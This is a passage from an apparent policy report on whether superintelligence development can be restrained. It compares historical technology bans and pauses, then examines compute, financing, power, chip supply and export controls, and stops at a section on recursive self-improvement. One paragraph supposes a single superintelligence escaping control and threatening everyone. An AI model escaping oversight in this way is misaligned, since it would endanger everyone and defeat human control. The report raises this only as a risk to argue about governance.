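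None of the eight advisers present endorsed building the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, so its members were turning down a weapon they thought could probably be built. Six of them wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets did build and use one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

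Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, wanted to invite all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought each side could verify the pledge even without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test. The six doubted that racing alone would gain much. All eight also asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, and they could refuse the Super partly because they already had this substitute.

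Truman asked three officials whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it, while Defense Secretary Louis Johnson supported it. The Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) lists Secretary of State Dean Acheson as a supporter too, but an article from Oxford University Press describes him as undecided. When the three met Truman on 31 January 1950, he had already decided to go ahead. He asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and the meeting ended after seven minutes, by Lilienthal's timing.

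In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), Truman promised that work on the bomb would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". No such plan was in sight. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal under which the United States would have kept its own bombs until international control was working. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the shock of a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail. Boudreaux, one of the researchers it reviews, says rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

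The first American test, in November 1952, released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Two weeks later the Americans exploded an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, which, as the Nuclear Museum points out, showed that very large bombs didn't require the new technology. The committee's military argument was therefore better than its reception suggests. But the Soviet Union had begun a high-priority programme at about the same time as the Americans, and tested a comparable bomb in 1955. American restraint probably wouldn't have prevented that test, but it might have delayed it, since Soviet scientists learned from the 1952 explosion that a much more powerful design was possible.

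Governments stopped making hydrogen bombs bigger. President Eisenhower vetoed a test more powerful than the 15-megaton explosion of 1954, and the largest bomb ever exploded dates from 1961. By then, a bigger bomb would have had hardly any military use.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Sixty years later, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* put the number of nuclear-armed countries at about ten, far fewer than could build the weapons. Governments had started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them.

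Nuclear weapons have great military value, but most governments that renounced them got something in return or avoided a punishment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. The United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea left it.

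Countries such as Sweden have refused to build nuclear weapons for more than half a century, and may never build them. Other countries built them, so these refusals have only limited how many countries own them.

Jeffrey Heninger, who did AI Impacts' case studies, believes that it is easier to prevent a technology from being invented than to prevent it from being copied. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulators shut down such a cluster, it rarely reappears elsewhere. Copying is easier than inventing because the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. By his count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. His view is encouraging for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet. But governments at war don't wait for a cluster to form. For example, the Manhattan Project built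 whole towns in the desert in under three years.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling, but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

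Sharpe concedes in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that the treaty was a relatively easy choice, since there was no direct economic incentive to make such weapons and armies had more effective ones. That fits the American decision to refuse them, which has lasted since 1969 as far as anyone knows. It does not explain why the Soviet Union never gave them up and spent so much on weapons that the Americans considered hardly worth having. Soviet officials seem to have suspected that the Americans were cheating as well, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise.

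### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. No law required anyone to comply, but apparently everyone did. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories with suitable containment, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done.

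The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and its organisers never meant it to be permanent. It gave scientists time to write rules, which the US government adopted in 1976 and then loosened as evidence of safety accumulated. In 1978 researchers got bacteria to make human insulin, and the industry that followed was worth billions.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with the present "gold rush" in AI. It argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The dates of the DNA pause fit this view. Berg asked for the pause before there were shareholders who would lose money by it, and Genentech, the company behind recombinant insulin, was founded in 1976,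 a year after Asilomar.

### Edited embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that later generations inherit the change. After 2012, the gene-editing tool CRISPR made this cheap enough for hundreds of laboratories to attempt. Many countries already had laws against using germline editing to start a pregnancy, and leading scientists at a 2015 summit said it would be irresponsible to do so until the procedure was safe and had broad public support.

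In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. As of 2023, Heninger knew of nobody else who had done the same. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued a technology that could make them more competitive, despite having no explicit agreement to hold back.

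The norm failed to prevent the first edited births, but it has so far prevented a thousand more. Whether that counts as success depends on how many violations are too many. The harm falls mainly on the edited children and their descendants, so a thousand cases would be much worse than three. The incentive to edit embryos was also weaker than it looks, because parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by having embryos tested, and a government that wanted more intelligent citizens would have to wait twenty years for the edited children to grow up.

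### Mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness. Proteins, for example, are made of "left-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness, so immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

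The researchers who warned against mirror life did so early, when they estimated that the ability to build a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They also gave up little, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules for drugs without creating a living mirror organism. The case shows that researchers can turn against their own line of work before a disaster happens. Because no one can build a mirror bacterium yet, it can't show whether people will resist building something once they are able to.

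### The cases side by side

Many of the entries below are judgements, especially those about how much the builder stood to gain.

| Case | Gain to the builder | Capable actors | Visibility of the work | Who would bear the harm | How long restraint held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Very large | One or two projects | Secret, despite huge plants | Enemy cities | Not at all in America | First test in July 1945 |
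| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Large, but disputed | Two states | Research secret, tests detectable | Civilians on all sides | Three months, as advice only | First test in November 1952 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Large | Dozens of states | Fairly high, with inspections | Enemies, and the owner if they retaliate | Over 50 years in most states | Continues, with about ten exceptions |
| Biological weapons | Small or moderate | Many states | Low, without inspections | Civilians, including the builder's own | Since 1969 in America, never in the Soviet Union | Russian admission in 1992, ban continues |
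| Recombinant DNA | Large, but mostly later | Dozens of laboratories | High, since scientists published | Laboratory staff and the public | About seven months | Work resumed under rules |
| Edited embryos | Moderate | Hundreds of laboratories | Low until a birth | The children and their descendants | Until 2018 | Three births and a prison sentence, ban continues |
| Mirror life | Small | None yet | High so far | Possibly everyone | Two years | Undecided |

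These seven cases show that people don't build every valuable technology as soon as they can, since dozens of governments could have had nuclear weapons decades ago and still have none. But the cases differ in six ways, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

Having fewer capable actors doesn't necessarily make restraint more likely. Only two states could build a hydrogen bomb, and both did, while hundreds of laboratories could edit an embryo and nearly all refrained. Agreements are easier to negotiate among few actors, but the two states feared each other, which gave them a reason to proceed that the laboratories didn't have.

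### Did restraint succeed only where little was at stake?

One objection is that people gave up technologies they hardly wanted. Generals had better weapons than anthrax, and parents had embryo testing. Sharpe's list of successes includes the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but he grants that it moved testing underground and didn't stop the arms race.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* studies geoengineering, nuclear power and Covid vaccine challenge trials. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000,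 but it supplied about a fifth. Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first such trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

These sums are large, but it is much less clear who would have received them. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone else. A vaccine company would have gained little by selling the same doses a month earlier. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about the recipients the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Restraint on nuclear power was also local, since France built plants while Italy banned them.

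Restraint is hard when those who could build a technology would keep most of the gain for themselves. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is the best counterexample. A state with its own bomb keeps the security it brings, so other states had to offset that gain with protection, trade and threats. This took continuous effort, but it shows that people can give up even a great advantage if others change their incentives.

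If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns against superintelligence, argues in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone, so there is nothing to give up by not building it. If that is right, superintelligence is less tempting than any weapon in the table. But the argument will deter only people who believe it. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb even though Oppenheimer's committee told him that it threatened the future of the human race.

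### How long a refusal can last

Some delays are unintended. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Deliberate delays can last much longer. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills half a million people a year.

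A delay can also make further delay more likely. Engineers usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them, so when a country stops building reactors, it also stops learning how to improve them. Heninger notes that countries now building nuclear plants still use designs from before 1970. But a taboo can disappear as quickly as one can form. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

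Most of the deliberate global pauses Heninger knows of have lasted about 50 years. He considers this useful evidence about a pause of 100 years and much weaker evidence about one of 1,000. He argues that an institution can last that long only if it convinces each new generation that it is worth keeping, and that even a police state would not survive if its own elite stopped believing in it. None of his examples shows that anyone has given up a technology permanently.

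### Where superintelligence fits

The gain from superintelligence would be at least as large as the gain from the atomic bomb, and developers expect to keep much of it. They also earn money before they reach it by selling each weaker model, whereas an unfinished hydrogen bomb was worth nothing. Judged only by what developers stand to gain, AI is harder to restrain than any of the seven cases.

The small number of capable actors is more favourable to restraint. *On Inevitability* points out that even North Korea built a nuclear weapon, while the whole of Europe is not a serious contender in AI. The harm would also fall on the builders, as with mirror life, which gives them a selfish reason to stop if they believe in the danger. The hydrogen bomb shows, however, that having few capable actors helps little when they fear each other.

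Large data centres are about as hard to hide as uranium plants, but AI Impacts notes that a centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to monitor AI chips even if they only want to slow or steer development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes as its models nuclear inspections and the chemical weapons treaty, which also has inspectors. The Soviet germ weapons programme supports that choice, because it continued in secret under a treaty that had no inspectors. But a stolen AI model would be harder to recover than a stolen bomb, because the thief could make any number of copies.

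The most serious flaw in comparing these technologies to superintelligence is that the world may survive fewer violations of a ban on superintelligence. About ten nuclear powers, one secret biological weapons programme and three gene-edited children are tolerable because the damage from those technologies grows with the number of people who use them. If a single superintelligence could escape control and threaten everyone, a ban that worked as well as the best of these would still fail.

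Superintelligence also lacks a clear decision point. Oppenheimer's committee could tell Truman exactly what to refuse, because nobody could find out whether a hydrogen bomb worked without building and exploding one. AI developers release somewhat better models every few months, and each looks much like the one before, so nobody knows which training run to refuse.

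## Measurements of money, chips and electricity

A severe enough shortage of money, chips or electricity would be a situational defeater, because it would prevent a training run even if nobody chose to stop it. Such a shortage would show in company accounts, trade statistics and satellite images well before it took effect. Most shortages, though, only delay a project or make it more expensive. A lack of resources would prevent superintelligence only if it capped compute, meaning that neither time nor money could remove the shortage.

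### How fast training compute has grown

Researchers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that the chips perform. Developers rarely publish this number, so outsiders estimate it. They can multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data and by six. Or they can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time.

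The two methods can be compared on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. At a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have performed about 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the two methods agree if the chips ran at about 37 percent of full speed. Most developers now keep the details of both their models and their clusters secret, which makes either estimate rough.

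Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can be sure that the trend held in 2026.

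One source of this growth, longer training runs, is about to run out. Developers have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of all scaling since 2018 to this increase. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, annual growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

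### Checking a forecast from 2024

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That would exceed the compute used to train GPT-4 by about the same factor as GPT-4's compute exceeded GPT-2's. The study separately estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

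| Possible limit | Largest run by 2030, as forecast (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | The largest sites are close to 1 gigawatt, and the record doubles every 10 months |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, inside the forecast range |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Developers now rely less on text from the web |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Untested, since known runs are thousands of times smaller |

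The known training runs are on schedule to meet the forecast. The run for Grok 4, which came out in 2025, was more than twice as large as fourfold growth a year from 2024 would have made it. Reaching the forecast would require a further 400-fold increase. At fourfold growth a year, that would take a little over four years, until near the end of 2029.

The study predicted that power would be the first limit to matter. It estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts and that one campus might have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so developers might have to spread the run over several sites. Since then, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, one site will reach 6 gigawatts around the beginning of 2029. Construction has also been quicker than Epoch AI once expected.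 Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028.

The chip forecast has also been accurate. The study projected that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30 to 100 percent, and that each year's chips would be about 44 percent faster than the last. This implies that new computing capacity would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. That is much slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not yet statistically significant.

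Data was the most uncertain item. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and reached its higher figures by adding images and video. It left out synthetic data, which models generate, because the evidence for it was mixed. Developers have since used synthetic data heavily in reasoning models, which learn partly by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, warns that reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities that a model has already learned from text, and that natural text will run out towards the end of the decade. The first concern is greatest for subjects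 where answers cannot be checked automatically, because they offer few problems suitable for this kind of training.

Latency limits how quickly a model can be trained, because each batch of training data has to pass through the model's layers in order before the next batch can begin. A larger model has more layers and needs more data, so above some size, training couldn't finish within nine months even with unlimited chips. The study estimated that this limit is 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, about 6,000 times the largest known run, and that better networks between chips could raise it.

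### Who is paying

The 2024 study left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run requires, but suggested that new models earning more than $20 billion in their first year might persuade investors. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $25 billion in February 2026, six months after the company released GPT-5.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* divides the same count into $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total overstates spending on AI by including Meta's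 consumer gadgets and payments by Alphabet and Amazon for content, but it leaves out existing leases and debts.

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts combined capital spending for 2026 at as much as $828 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In the third quarter, all of these companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their businesses generated in cash. This was foreseeable, because The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* had reported that spending by the largest cloud companies was growing at about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow at about 23 percent. Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

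The developers that rent this capacity are in a weaker financial position. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic's compute bill for the same quarter was nearly $10 billion, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

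Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in AI compute. It examined Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent nearly all of the $50 billion. About $34.5 billion went to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the loan, which this promise covered, and 8.5 percent on a smaller part that it did not cover and that would be repaid last. Google made a similar promise for the data centres.

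That conclusion seems right for 2026, but the guarantees come from companies that profit from the same boom. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google would lose sales just as lenders called on their guarantees. The Information disagrees, arguing that capital, not compute, is now the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 6 gigawatts for the forecast run would cost $300 billion, a little more than a third of what the five companies plan to spend in 2026.

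A single run on that scale is therefore affordable, but continued growth at the present rate isn't. The largest developers' compute has been able to grow faster than the world's because others were using most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Once they are using all of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To quadruple compute each year while chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Only an economy that AI had already transformed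 could pay that. The expense will probably force growth to slow within a few years, though it doesn't cap the total amount of compute.

### Commitments and share prices as motives

Companies still owe most of the $3 trillion, so the textbook advice to ignore money already spent doesn't apply to it. A company with a 30-year lease on a data centre pays rent whether or not the chips inside are running, so running them adds little cost, while leaving them idle is expensive.

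A company that pauses also has to answer to its shareholders, who can push it towards restraint or away from it. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* argued that much of the big tech companies' market value rested on future AI profits, so cutting spending would look like a loss of confidence and sink their share prices. By July, investors seemed to prefer restraint. Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent after it raised its spending forecast, while Apple, which had stayed out of the spending race, was heading for its best month in three years. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) quotes a fund manager as saying that investors once welcomed higher capital spending but now prefer less of it.

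The problem is worse for developers preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Buyers pay for expected growth, so a developer that announced a halt shortly before its listing would raise much less money. Listing also requires a developer to disclose its accounts. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) observed in April that as the developers came closer to listing, they would find it harder to hide how much of their revenue went on compute. They had to spend more as they gained customers to serve.

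These pressures encourage companies to keep their chips busy, but not necessarily to build superintelligence. An undated estimate by Epoch AI divides the electricity that AI uses about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for customers). A ban on larger training runs would not affect inference, so the chips could keep earning rent. Amazon's chief executive expects demand to exceed the company's capacity in both 2026 and 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *The new maths*. Existing commitments therefore give companies a strong reason to oppose a halt to all AI work, but a weaker reason to oppose a limit on the most capable models. But customers tend to want the newest model, so a developer that stopped improving its own might lose them to one that didn't.

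### What a crash would do

On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of fears about AI spending and partly because the chip maker Intel gave a poor forecast. A real crash would also affect lenders. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that the ratings firm Moody's warned that spending plans could threaten the credit of six companies. Another firm had already downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk. If lenders became too worried to lend, the first projects to be cancelled would be data centres not yet under construction, and the first companies to fail would be developers that depend on new loans. If a developer defaulted, its guarantors would have to pay what they had guaranteed.

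Revenue may fall short. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, published by DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry will need about $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. In 2026 the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was around a twentieth of that.

A crash would be a situational defeater, but probably only while it lasted. Microsoft made nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest financial year, so it could carry on with its own money and buy other companies' chips cheaply. Commentators often compare the boom with that of the late 1990s, when American telecom companies built networks that took a decade to become profitable. Those networks stayed in the ground, and people later used them. Chips age much faster than cables, but buildings, grid connections and research results would survive a crash. A government that wanted superintelligence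 for military reasons could also replace private investors, as the American government paid for the atomic bomb.

### Electricity and local opposition

The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, twice as much as in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI. The forecast run, at 6 gigawatts for nine months, would use about 39 terawatt-hours, or 4 percent of the projected 2030 total.

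Delivering that electricity to one place is harder than generating it. The agency says that delays in grid connections limit growth, and that plans in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can carry. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* reports that in the United States a new transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant has recently waited about five years for a connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. In Silicon Valley, two finished data centres stood empty because the utilities couldn't connect them.

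Developers can avoid much of the queue by building gas or solar plants beside their data centres, which takes less than two years. The cost isn't prohibitive. The study estimated that power for a training run in 2030 would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. Expansion on the necessary scale also has a precedent, since the United States added 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Grid queues therefore delay some sites by years and make the others more expensive, but they don't cap the total amount of compute.

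Local opposition works in a similar way. InfoCom's *Η επενδυτική κούρσα στην AI ξεπερνά το ένα τρισ. δολάρια* (2026) reports that American utilities have passed some of their grid upgrade costs on to other customers, which has strengthened resistance to new data centres. Oregon responded by charging large users more to lower the cost for households. Such a charge matters little to a developer that spends most of its money on chips. If power costs 40 percent as much as the chips, a 25 percent surcharge on power raises their combined cost by about 7 percent.

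Refusing permission for a data centre limits compute more than a surcharge does, but only in the place that refuses. Anthropic's five data centre projects have several developers, so if one project is blocked, it can proceed with the other four. To cap compute, opponents would have to win almost everywhere, including in countries that want the investment. Opposition in many places at once might still produce national rules. Those would be a motivational defeater, since the limit would come from people's choices rather than a shortage of resources.

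### Memory, packaging and Taiwan

An AI chip consists of processors and stacks of fast memory, which a manufacturer joins in a process called advanced packaging. The 2024 study identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks in chip production, and both are still in short supply. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which make the memory, have favoured AI customers, leaving less for phones, cars and ordinary computers. Apple has raised the prices of its laptops and tablets. The hourly price of renting an AI chip also rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

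So far, the AI industry has dealt with the shortage by outbidding other buyers. Production has also kept growing. The total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The shortage raises prices and causes some delay, but it should ease as factories open, unless demand grows as fast as supply.

A more serious weakness is that AI chip production depends so heavily on two companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips, most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A war that destroyed TSMC's plants would stop most production of advanced AI chips. No amount of money could replace that production quickly, because new plants take years to build and need specialised workers and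 equipment from many suppliers.

A war over Taiwan comes closest of all the physical limits to a cap, but it would limit only new chips. The forecast training run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Manufacturers had sold about that many by the end of 2025, and have sold many more since. A government could still attempt such a run after the war began if it commandeered most of the chips in its country and could connect them, and the war would give it a motive to try. The war would probably delay growth in the world's compute by several years and start a race for the remaining chips.

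### Export controls

American export controls leave China short of chips. The effect shows in Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger uses Huawei's own chips and has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, equivalent to roughly 105,000 H100s. Colossus 1, an earlier site in Tennessee, held the world record in September 2024 with about 100,000, according to Epoch AI. By this measure, China was a little over two years behind in November 2026. However, one site is a poor guide to a whole country, since China may have larger ones that outsiders haven't found, and can train a model across several.

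Some chips also get past the controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a gap in the trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, it amounts to less than half a percent of what five American companies plan to invest in 2026 alone.

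Export controls therefore delay China and raise its costs. They do much less to lower the chance that someone builds superintelligence, because they don't restrict the leading developers. In the long run they may raise that chance, since they give China a reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on other countries.

### How many years a shortage costs

Suppose that a developer has managed a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wants one of 2 × 10²⁹, which is 400 times as large. If its compute is multiplied by the same factor g every year, the wait is

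years = ln(400) ÷ ln(g)

With g at 5, Epoch AI's current figure, it takes 3.7 years. The table shows what various setbacks at the start would do.

| What happens | Years to reach the target | Postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth every year | 3.7 | None |
| All growth stops for two years, then resumes | 5.7 | 2 years |
| No new power for two years, but newer chips use it better | 5.4 | 1.7 years |
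| Spending halves, then compute grows fivefold a year again | 4.2 | 5 months |
| Spending halves and then stays flat | 16.8 | 13 years |

In the third case, the developer replaces its chips, and each year's chips do 28 percent more work per watt, the average improvement from 2010 to 2024. In the last case, compute grows only because chips give 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. That is somewhat too pessimistic, because a developer could keep using its old chips alongside the new ones.

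If investment halves but growth then resumes, the shock sets compute back by one doubling, which is about five months at fivefold annual growth or nine months at 2.5-fold growth. If spending stops growing, a compute target that would have been reached at the end of this decade moves to the 2040s. Whether growth resumes therefore matters much more than the shock itself. Even without a shock, *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, when companies can no longer keep multiplying their budgets. Progress equal to that of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

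None of the setbacks in the table puts the target out of reach for good.

### Algorithmic efficiency and the unknown requirement

Developers also find ways to get the same result from less compute. By one recent measurement, the amount of work that the world's AI chips could do when running finished models for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from using the chips better.

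Savings in training matter more here. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. If spending halves and then stays flat, the wait falls from 16.8 years to about six. Even if nobody could ever use more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a result that takes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP today would be achievable after about nine years. A fixed limit on compute, whether set by scarcity or a treaty, therefore becomes weaker as methods improve.

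But a chip shortage slows the search for methods that need fewer chips, because researchers find such methods by running experiments, which use about a third of AI's electricity. The easiest savings may also come first, as Thorstad's fishing pond suggests. AI that does research could counter both effects, or it might not have enough chips to run on.

No measurement shows how much compute superintelligence needs. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen linearly since September 2024 while training compute grew exponentially, the same pattern Thorstad found in chess and weather prediction. No score on the index marks superintelligence, and a model might reach any score and still lack some ability that superintelligence requires. If 10³⁰ FLOP is enough with today's methods, training compute that grows fivefold a year would reach it in under five years, and even flat spending would reach it in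 about 19. If superintelligence takes 10³⁵ FLOP, fivefold annual growth would need 12 years, far longer than anyone could afford to sustain it, and flat spending would need 48.

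## Observations of how AI is developed

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to build superintelligence, and AI now does part of the research to find them. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. If this works well, superintelligence could arrive years earlier. It could also reduce the number of developers that matter, because the first to automate its research might leave the others behind unless they can copy its discoveries.

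### How the loop would work

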